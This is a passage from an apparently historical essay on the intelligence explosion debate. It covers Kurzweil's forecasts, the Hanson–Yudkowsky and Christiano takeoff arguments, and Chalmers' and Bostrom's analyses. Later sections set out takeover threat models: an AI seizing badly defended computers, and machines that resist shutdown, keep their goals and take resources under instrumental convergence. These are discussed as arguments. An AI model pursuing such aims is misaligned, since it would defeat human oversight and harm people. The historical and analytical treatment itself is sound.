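Yudkowsky added a way to pause the AI's self-improvement in the early stages, which he called controlled ascent. The AI counts the changes it has made to itself since its programmers last checked. At 50,000 changes, it loses the goal of improving further and calls the programmers. At 51,000, it stops altogether until they arrive. He wanted these pauses to be short so that a less careful project could not use them to get ahead.

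Yudkowsky relied on little else to deal with such projects. He expected the best researchers to have the most advanced projects and to take friendliness seriously, and he thought Congress would enforce unworkable rules. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called this neglect of politics a fundamental error. *Creating Friendly AI* partly supports Hibbard, because Yudkowsky conceded there that once computing became cheap enough for brute force to work, a team that skipped friendliness would finish first. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects, but not a hundred.

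### Joy's call to stop

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, agreed with the futurists about the power of the technology but wanted scientists to relinquish the most dangerous research. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, he traced his alarm to a conversation with Ray Kurzweil in 1998. Joy grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three might copy themselves. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large organisation, but he feared that knowledge alone might be enough for a small group to do comparable damage with these technologies. He cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent for relinquishing them.

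Yudkowsky objected that Joy's "we" assumed a united humanity. If humanity were united enough to relinquish AI, he wrote in 2001, it could more easily end world hunger. He argued that computers would keep getting cheaper, putting AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of factions within countries, and finally of a lone hacker in a basement. He suggested abolishing nuclear weapons first as a test, since they have hardly any civilian uses. Kurzweil preferred to give up only narrow categories of research, such as work on nanotechnology that can copy itself in the wild, and to spend more on defences.

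Joy's precedent is weakened by the fact that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme. This supports Yudkowsky's view that some parties would cheat, but it does not show that a delay would be worthless. Yudkowsky thought in 2001 that it would be, partly because he believed that extra years would not make a friendly machine easier to build. After concluding that he did not know how to build one, he had much more reason to want time, and in the 2020s he became a leading advocate of an international halt.

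### Kurzweil's curves and Lanier's reply

The public mostly learned of the singularity through Kurzweil, an inventor of speech recognition software and musical synthesisers, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. In it he argues that change is accelerating, under what he calls the "law of accelerating returns". His main evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy, from the punched-card machines of the 1890 American census onwards. Each technology eventually reaches its limits, but on his chart a new one has taken over each time, as electromechanical devices gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

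The curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth gives a straight line. Kurzweil put the doubling time at about three years early in the twentieth century, two years in the middle and one year by the end. A simple model in the book suggests why. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys, *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *N* the amount people spend on computing:

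V = a·W

dW/dt = b·N·V

Here *a* and *b* are constants. If spending is constant, the two equations make *V* grow exponentially at the rate a·b·N. If spending itself grows at a rate *g*, that growth rate rises too, and the solution is:

V = V₀·exp[(r₀/g)·(eᵍᵗ − 1)]

where r₀ is the growth rate at the start. The doubling time keeps shrinking, but *V* stays finite at every date, unlike in Solomonoff's model. If the growth rate tripled between 1900 and 2000, as Kurzweil's figures imply, then *g* is about 1.1% a year, and the doubling time would fall from one year in 2000 to four months in 2100.

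Kurzweil estimated that a machine needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do what a human brain does. He expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing power around 2020, and 10²⁶ calculations per second by 2045, the year for which he forecast the singularity. That increase requires about 33 doublings, or one every nine months. He supposed that spending on computing would reach a trillion dollars a year by then, enough to buy a billion of the thousand-dollar machines, each with as much computing power as ten billion human brains.

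Kurzweil's forecast does not require AI that does AI research. Human engineers produced the growth up to 2005, using ordinary computers as tools, and Kurzweil projected that it would continue. The software would come from scanning the brain and copying its methods, which people can also do. He did expect machines to improve their own designs later, but his dates did not depend on it. Yudkowsky's argument is about machines improving themselves, and it gives no date. He says on his website that the singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. People still confused the two men. One journalist interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 on the mistaken assumption that he was a disciple of Kurzweil, and later wrote Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

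Five years before the book appeared, Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had attacked the claim that better hardware would lead to machine intelligence. In his essay "One Half a Manifesto" (2000), he accepted that chips get exponentially better but denied that programs do. If anything, he thought, software gets slower and more bloated as it fills the extra memory, and large programs remain brittle. He joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from the superintelligent robots. If he was right, a computer as powerful as a brain would still lack intelligent software.

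Kurzweil replied that a speech recognition program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000 in 1985, while a better one with 100,000 words cost $50 in 2000. This comparison is a poor test because the later program also ran on far faster computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer better evidence against Lanier. They estimate how much the computation needed for a given performance falls each year, which leaves out improvements in hardware. Lanier's complaint was fair for the hand-written programs of 2000, but today's AI systems learn most of what they do from data, and he did not foresee how much that would change the rate of progress.

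### Money and institutions

The Singularity Institute was tiny in its first years. Timelines records that it announced its own programming language, Flare, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. The Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Within the year it found its first major patron, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, who matched $100,000 of donations and joined its board of advisors. Another donor and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, later offered to match up to $125,000. In 2009, two former employees stole $118,803 from the Institute.

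In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which gave the movement a place in a university. The institute's staff could work as academic philosophers while studying how the world might end. In 2014 Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a much larger audience.

The Singularity Institute in California promoted the idea to the public through the Singularity Summit, which Thiel, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky started at Stanford in May 2006. The conference took place every year until 2012, in the Bay Area or New York. AI researchers, potential donors and Kurzweil's readers attended.

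Yudkowsky meanwhile tried to recruit by teaching people to reason. He had told his mailing list in 2003 that the Institute needed extremely bright programmers, and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. The book became several years of blog posts, first on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, where the two men also held their debate on takeoff speed. From February 2009 the posts appeared on LessWrong, a community site Yudkowsky set up. The Institute called LessWrong a key venue for recruitment, and many of its visiting fellows first heard of it there. Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, brought in several of the larger donors.

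In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell published a long explanation of why he did not plan to recommend the Institute to donors. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director since November 2011, was already making it more professional. In December 2012 Singularity University, a school that Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it had bought the Summit. In January 2013 the Institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in April it announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematics, which separated it from Kurzweil's version of the singularity in both name and substance.

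Mainstream AI researchers began to join the movement at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The organiser was the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the year before. Many attendees signed an open letter calling for research on making AI reliable and beneficial. Elon Musk then gave 10 million dollars for such research, and that summer the institute awarded about 7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy, to 37 teams.

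### Did the group hasten what it feared?

Shane Legg, a New Zealand researcher who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, commented on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* in 2008. He thought that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would miss important things, and that the work would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so he concluded that a project that put safety first was unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness was not a separate module to add later, and that people who wanted to press on did not understand even the basic problems he had found, which he saw as "automatic killers". Legg answered that a small group working on a harder version of the problem, with fewer methods, was unlikely to affect the future of humanity at all.

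Two years later Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit in San Francisco, and they used the trip to meet Thiel, as the journalist Cade Metz recounts in his book *Genius Makers*. Thiel's fund became DeepMind's first major investor. Tallinn and Musk also invested, and Google bought the company in 2014.

Google's purchase helped lead to the creation of OpenAI. Musk had read Bostrom's book and did not trust Google with superintelligence. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to him that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman was now using Vinge's argument from competition as a reason to enter the race. Altman, Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI that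 December, with Thiel among the backers. Dario Amodei, who joined OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, had sat in on a 2011 phone call between Karnofsky and Tallinn about the Singularity Institute's work.

Altman made the charge himself on Twitter in February 2023. He wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" by interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when few investors would consider it, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent, and he had an interest in showing that even the people who warned about AI had helped to build it. But the meetings and investments happened, and Yudkowsky has called the launch of OpenAI a disaster for humanity's chances.

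It is harder to say how much the group sped up the development of AI. The neural network that transformed the field in 2012 came from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto, which owed nothing to the Extropians or the Singularity Institute, and Google had started its own deep learning project the year before. Large companies would surely have invested in AI once it worked that well. The group had the most influence earlier, when a few million dollars and some encouragement decided whether a company could openly pursue AGI. It probably brought forward the founding of DeepMind and the rivalry that led to OpenAI. Because of the group, the founders of both companies also knew the arguments about catastrophe before they started, though Altman's message to Musk shows that these arguments could persuade people to build the technology as well as to hold back.

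## The dispute over a fast or slow takeoff, 2008 to 2025

Legg and Yudkowsky had disagreed about whether a careful project could finish first. How much that matters depends on how far ahead the winner would be. In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky began a long argument about this on Overcoming Bias. They called a sudden escape by one system "foom". Yudkowsky meant that the system would become far more intelligent than anything else over weeks or hours, and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. Hanson thought it worth watching for a transition some time in the next century to world growth a hundred or a thousand times faster, based on past jumps in economic growth. But he expected the transition to take several years and a whole economy to make it together.

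### Tools that improve tools

Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that has found tools that help to improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson accepted that tools help to make better tools, but he thought that periods especially favourable to this usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

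The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that giving the team a glimpse of modern software would have made much difference. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He couldn't recall any small team that had gained sudden power by improving its own tools.

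Yudkowsky replied that takeovers of the world had already happened twice, with the first life and with the human brain. Hanson agreed that our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, but noted that the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly. He thought this was mainly because people could by then copy one another's methods. On this view, the danger from an AI project depends partly on how easily its competitors can find out what it is doing.

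### An optimiser that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his loop left out the most important component, his engineers' brains. He divided history into things that do the designing and the things they design. Cats did nothing to improve the natural selection that produced them, and science has not rewired the human brains that produced it. A few inventions, such as sexual reproduction and writing, improved the designing process a little, and he thought everything sped up afterwards. An AI that found a better way to store memories could use it to store its own, which would make it a better designer when it tackled the next problem.

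This doesn't guarantee an explosion. A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, can optimise its own code, but it gets only a single boost of perhaps 50%. Yudkowsky thought that Lenat's Eurisko had improved some of its own rules of thumb, which led to a few more improvements before the process ran out. In his analogy with a nuclear chain reaction, both programs stayed below the threshold. If each improvement leads on average to *k* others, and *k* is below 1, one improvement produces an average of 1/(1 − k) in total, counting itself. That total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A smooth, gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which Yudkowsky called a "keyhole" and thought very unlikely.

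Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive. If you model only two things that speed each other up, your equations can easily run to infinity. In the real economy dozens of factors change together, with several feedback loops among them, and the result is usually exponential growth with rare jumps. This is a strong objection, because the range of conditions that produces steady growth can't be very narrow if economies fall within it so regularly. Yudkowsky answered that all those loops ran through human brains that stayed the same. No economic record covers a case in which the brains improve too.

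Yudkowsky's main evidence about better brains came from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees. Evolution also did not slow down as it approached humans, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. This counts against the idea that intelligence gets abruptly harder to improve somewhere below the human level. The evidence does not cover higher levels, and a designer might use up the easy improvements faster than blind selection does. Yudkowsky considered that possibility, but he wondered why the slowdown should happen to begin so close to human ability.

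Hanson tested the theory on more recent history. If changes to the design process matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did. But the three increases look similar in size. Yudkowsky's account also seemed to credit writing with the rise of farming. Hanson thought it more plausible that farming led to writing, because few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers.

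Hanson also distrusted new concepts that nobody had tested on familiar cases. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only concepts tested before it appeared. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. His concession limits how much the lack of a precedent can reassure anyone, though it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's theory is right.

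### One winner or many

By the end of 2008, Hanson thought the main disagreement was over whether the growth would be local. He distinguished a system's "architecture", its basic design, from its "content", the many small pieces of knowledge inside it. If AI systems improve mainly by gathering content, and developers share standards and buy content from one another, the whole industry may grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. A local explosion needs a series of powerful insights about architecture, each found quickly and kept private. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million. Hanson thought even this would be far from enough, and said he had seen little in AI research except variations on a few old designs.

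In 2010 Hanson made the point by comparing minds to cities, in a joke about a "city-ularity". The land around New York was worth trillions of dollars because of how people had organised the city, so a genius with a deep theory of cities could apparently design a better one, grow rich and conquer the world. Nobody worries about this, because a good city depends on getting a great many details right, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds.

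Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect a single winner:

- AI systems with different designs would struggle to share what they learn. Even two copies of the same program that see an apple separately may store the idea of it in different forms.
- Human abilities depend on one another. He thought an AI that could do biology research as a person does would also be able to learn many other jobs, just as an economy able to make toasters can also make light bulbs.
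- An AI might suddenly get far more hardware by renting it or by taking over badly defended computers. Human ancestors took about five million years to grow brains five times as large, whereas a program might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

He added that humans would be in trouble even if the AI systems did share everything and advance together, because nobody could upgrade a human brain to keep up. Hanson replied that the AI systems would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would threaten those institutions. The two men debated again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital and still disagreed.

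### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the dispute into a research problem. He asked about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking a mind can do after it works on improving itself, and how much further improvement that extra thinking allows. An intelligence explosion requires these returns to stay high enough for long enough.

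He proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as a curve and say which curves history had already ruled out. For example, someone might claim that each equal step in intelligence takes ten times as much work as the last. If natural selection worked at a constant rate, each step in human evolution should then have taken ten times as long as the one before. That did not happen, so the claim fails for natural selection, though it could still be true of AI researchers.

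Other records are harder to interpret. Chips improved exponentially while their designers' brains stayed the same, and Yudkowsky thought it would be strange if growth remained merely exponential once the improving computers did the research. But chip companies also hired more and more engineers, so each doubling may have been getting harder. In chess, a program that searches through possible moves needs exponentially more computing for each equal gain in playing strength, whereas a person's rating seems to rise roughly in proportion to the time spent studying. Yudkowsky had explained the difference in 2008 by arguing that people learn the regularities of the game, so they don't have to search every move. AI research could follow either curve, depending on whether it is more like searching moves or learning regularities.

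The paper left its main questions open, but its proposal improved the debate by letting Hanson's appeal to economic history and Yudkowsky's appeal to evolution count as evidence about the same quantity. Economists later tried to estimate that quantity as the returns to research.

### A slightly worse version first

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, took over the case for a gradual takeoff with *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018). He argued that it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than to do the thing itself. He therefore expected that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will build a slightly less capable one that already transforms the world. Similarly, an AI that is mediocre at AI research should come before one that is excellent at it. By the time the excellent one arrives, many organisations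 will be using its predecessors, and it will speed up progress that is already fast.

Christiano also answered the argument from chimpanzees. Natural selection did not favor chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so a small change in their brains might have made them much better at it. AI companies want useful systems at every stage and will work on the abilities that make them useful. This weakens Yudkowsky's best evidence for a sudden jump, provided the companies know how to improve those abilities gradually. But if some crucial ability appears only when all the parts are in place, a slightly worse version may be almost useless.

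He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The order matters because output will normally also double over any four years that include a one-year doubling. The table shows two hypothetical paths.

| Path | Growth in years 1 to 4 | Growth in year 5 | Output after four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
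| Gradual | 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% | 100% | 2.24 times the start | slow |
| Sudden | 3%, 3%, 5%, 10% | 100% | 1.23 times the start | fast |

Even the slow path would be unprecedented. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, whereas China averaged about 10% during its boom. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

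Both sides can check the test, but it measures the economy as well as AI. Laws, habits and slow customers might keep capable systems out of most workplaces for years. AI could then improve gradually while output barely moved, and the takeoff would count as fast when the effects arrived all at once.

"Slow" is also misleading. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual progress to Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one a millimetre away. The length of a takeoff also depends on where the measurement starts. In a comment on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI forecasting, put the chance of a takeoff in under three years at about 50%. He was counting from AI that could do 20% of the world's intellectual work to AI that could do all of it. When he counted only AI research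 and development, the chance fell to about 30%. He expected that research to be well on its way to automation before the wider economy reached the 20% mark, so the second period starts earlier.

### Counting sudden jumps

If Christiano's argument is right, big leaps in technology should be rare. Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, looked for such leaps and measured each one in years of progress at the previous rate (AI Impacts, 2019). If a technology usually improves by one unit a year and then gains 100 units in a single step, the leap counts as 100 years of progress. A technology that stagnates for 100 years and then catches up all at once does not count, because it has only returned to its old trend.

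Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 technological trends. Ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once, and another five produced between ten and a hundred years. The first nuclear weapons, for example, hugely increased explosive power for a given weight. A rougher count in a blog post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies.

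Both sides can use these numbers. Some jumps equal a century or more of earlier progress, so nobody can rule out a sudden takeoff by saying that technology always progresses smoothly. But we can't use the counts to estimate how often jumps happen, because AI Impacts (2015) did not pick the trends at random. Jumps are also easier to find in measurements that few people were trying to improve. Many rich companies now compete on the same measurements in AI, so there should be fewer easy gains left for one of them to make all at once. Ten years of progress at once may also mean little if earlier progress was very slow, and a technology can change the world in a few years without any jumps.

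### The Olympiad forecast

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano went through "Takeoff speeds" in an online chat and quickly got stuck on its claim that a slower takeoff means faster progress. Christiano meant that AI would have large effects earlier if weaker systems were already useful. Yudkowsky (2021) called this framing disingenuous, because when superintelligence comes within reach also depends on who is right. On the graph he preferred, the slow path begins to rise a little before the fast one peaks, but peaks later. The claim is true of the period before superintelligence, but it is misleading if the date of superintelligence also changes.

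Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a forecast they disagreed on that would be settled before AI transformed or ended the world. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the world's best school students attempt six very hard problems. In February 2022 Christiano posted their probabilities in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at one of them. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for gold. One reader thought an AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold, because some kinds of problem that are hard for people are easy for computers.

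Google's AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six, just enough for gold. Both models missed the same problem, which was by far the hardest. Yudkowsky's forecast of the medal was therefore the better one.

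If each man's number fairly reflects his view, an AI winning gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right would now give Yudkowsky's view 67%. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's view would have risen only to 52%. Christiano had agreed in advance that losing would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, which is the same factor of two.

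Even that may overstate what the medal shows about takeoff. Both men thought gold unlikely, and their forecasts were mostly about when AI would become good at mathematics. Christiano had said that a gold medal might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which is a change in his timeline. AI's progress from solving four problems to solving five looks gradual. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved, so the contest hardly tested AI on problems of intermediate difficulty. A forecaster could have made the worse prediction about the medal and still be right about how gradually AI will improve.

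### What events have borne out

The blog post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* offers a fairer test by scoring the two men on their whole debate rather than only their best or worst guesses. Their predictions about AI research have a mixed record, partly because neither expected language models, the neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text and now dominate the field.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense by having people write down facts one at a time. Hanson admired the size of the collection and expected serious AI projects to import it. Yudkowsky said he would not fear Cyc even with a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon, and later developers found that AI could learn far more from ordinary text. He was also right that one system could learn many jobs. The same language model can write software, answer legal questions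 and explain biology. Hanson's favourite route, scanning human brains and running them as software, is still a long way off.

Yudkowsky rejected neural networks. He thought that people had to understand intelligence before they could safely build it, and that a good enough design might run on a desktop computer. AI companies instead made progress with huge data centres and networks whose workings they understood poorly. They didn't need to find his efficient design first, though it may still be possible. He later conceded that neural networks had become more capable and more general much faster than his arguments to Hanson had implied.

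Hanson did better on competition. By 2025, several companies were building similar systems from published ideas, and a new leader's advantage usually lasted months. The companies shared much more than Yudkowsky had expected, including basic designs, training text and the outputs of one another's models. The importance of training text also fits Hanson's emphasis on content, although he was wrong about how computers would acquire it. After the rise of language models, he still put the chance of AI doom below 1% in *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* (Shapira, 2024), while Shapira put it at about 50%.

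Christiano's picture of gradual improvement fits the language models well, since each impressive system followed a slightly worse one that people were already using, but he underestimated the speed. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Christiano said in 2026 that things had moved "way faster than I anticipated" and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. If that happened and world output then doubled within a year, there would have been no time for a four-year doubling first, so the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own test even though the technology had improved step by step.

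In 2008 Yudkowsky described a path on which programmers with only partial insight push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, while the AI itself cannot improve its own design. He thought this unlikely and said its happening would count against his view to some degree. Progress up to 2025 looked a good deal like this path. He also predicted that if programmers pushed such a system past the level of a very smart human, it would not go on improving smoothly without an explosion. That prediction was still untested in 2025, because humans were still directing the research.

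## The philosophers' argument and its critics, 2010 to 2024

Academic philosophers mostly ignored the idea of an intelligence explosion while Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog. Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, thought this was a shame. After speaking at the 2009 Singularity Summit, he put Good's argument into numbered premises in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

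### Chalmers' three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His argument runs:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Conclusion: there will be AI++.

Each line also has a time limit of decades or centuries, and the proviso "absent defeaters".

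Chalmers has two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce what it does, so they will be able to build AI by copying a brain. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should manage it much faster. Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, found a gap in the argument from evolution. Intelligent beings will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if it failed to evolve on almost every other, so our existence is weak evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Chalmers gave the argument from evolution a secondary role in his 2012 reply to commentators.

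Some philosophers deny that a machine could ever understand anything or be conscious. Chalmers avoids the dispute by judging intelligence on behaviour alone. A machine that behaved like a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it had any experiences.

Extension depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not give people more intelligent children. Copying a brain isn't either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is a much better candidate, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and AI companies have since extended their language models in this way many times. The premise could still fail if intelligence had a ceiling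 close to the human level, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached one.

### The proportionality thesis

Amplification requires that an increase in intelligence always lead to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good left this premise unstated, and Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis.

Suppose humans build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can design another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and after 49 generations the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as humans. If each gain is instead half the size of the last, as in Ord's example, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. That might still be enough for AI+, but it falls far short of AI++.

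As evidence for the thesis, Chalmers notes that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person seems relatively small, yet it led to a computer in one case and nothing of importance in the other. He therefore thinks a 10% gain could well lead to a next gain of more than 10%. He adds that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, and only for the number of generations needed to reach superintelligence. Even with diminishing returns, a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would produce some of the effects of an explosion.

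Percentages of intelligence may not mean much. Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so he restricts it to scales that fit our ordinary sense of "far more intelligent". He also gives a version that doesn't rely on the notion of intelligence. It needs an ability, such as programming, that helps its possessor create systems with more of the same ability. If better programmers can write programs that program better still, programming ability grows explosively. Other abilities grow explosively with it only to the extent that they depend on it. Chalmers finds such dependence more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. This version, from 2010, fairly describes what AI companies now hope to achieve by automating their own software work.

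### What could stop it

Chalmers uses the term "defeaters" for things that keep people or machines from using abilities they have. He divides them into unfavourable situations, such as a disaster or a shortage of energy or money, and motives. People might not want to create AI+, or might use laws, money or armies to stop others from creating it. Machines might decide against building successors because their designers made them reluctant or because the machines saw that it was not in their own interests.

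Chalmers thought that motives were the most likely defeaters, but he doubted that anyone could prevent the research indefinitely. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that their government would not try, since a foreign power might then get there first. The philosopher Jesse Prinz pointed out that the proviso leaves a lot open, because the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters. Chalmers was content with the conditional conclusion, but a government deciding whether to prepare needs a probability, which his argument does not supply.

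### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) replaced the question of whether each machine can design a better one with a question about speed. His formula is:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort, adjusted for quality, that people and machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort the next unit of improvement takes. Progress speeds up if optimisation power grows faster than recalcitrance.

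For a short numerical case, let *I* be the AI's ability, and set it to 1 at the moment when AI contributes as much design effort as its human developers. The developers' effort stays at 1 and the AI's effort equals *I*. With recalcitrance *R* and time in months, the formula becomes:

dI/dt = 0.0385·(1 + I)/R

The constant makes ability double every 18 months when the developers work alone and *R* equals 1/*I*. The table compares three assumptions about recalcitrance, all with the same initial rate of progress.

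| As ability grows, recalcitrance | Ability doubles after | Ability after 18 months | A thousandfold gain takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls in inverse proportion (R = 1/I) | 7.5 months | infinite | just under 18 months |
| stays the same (R = 1) | 10.5 months | 3 | about 13 years |
| rises in proportion (R = I) | 15.4 months | 2.1 | about 2,150 years |

The AI does a growing share of the work in all three cases, but the time to a thousandfold gain ranges from a year and a half to two thousand years. Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Bostrom's best-known example makes the assumption in the top row. Bostrom based the example on the history of computing. If ability doubles every 18 months while effort stays constant, each additional unit of ability must take less effort than the last. He also listed ways in which improvement might become easy once AI neared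 the human level. For instance, developers could give it faster hardware, let it read a whole library, or find a single missing insight.

### From speed to danger

Bostrom thought that the takeoff in an intelligence explosion would probably last between minutes and a few years, and that one project might then get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. This could be harmless if the machine's goals matched ours, but he used two further theses to argue that it would be dangerous.

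The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom's famous example is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine could understand human morality without caring about it, as Yudkowsky had already concluded.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can make more of them if it stays switched on, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent and acquires more energy and raw materials. The same aims would help a machine whose goal is to prove theorems. Such a machine might harm people without hating them, by taking the resources they live on.

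Chalmers thought machines might decline to build better ones. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) makes this seem less likely by counting self-improvement among the aims of almost any AGI. But a machine that aims to keep its present goal faces an alignment problem of its own if it doesn't know how to give its successor the same goal, so it may wait.

Both theses are weaker than people sometimes assume. Orthogonality concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals developers are likely to produce. Convergence applies most strongly to a machine that has an unlimited goal and plans far ahead. A system whose goal is to finish one small task with minimal effort gains little from seizing a power station. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on how developers train their systems as well as on how fast those systems improve.

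### Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They were attacking Kurzweil's date of 2045, but their argument also casts doubt on the equivalence premise. They argued that the singularity would require software as capable as the mind as well as faster computers, and that writing such software would require a detailed scientific understanding of human cognition. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress towards that understanding, because the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They expected people still to be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

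Allen and Greaves supported this with the failures of AI at the time. A program that played excellent chess could not use that skill to play other games. The best programs for medical diagnosis contained immensely detailed information about the human body but couldn't infer that a tightrope walker must have good balance. Allen and Greaves blamed the order in which researchers worked. Children first acquire general knowledge and then refine it, whereas AI researchers had built programs with narrow expertise and hoped to combine them.

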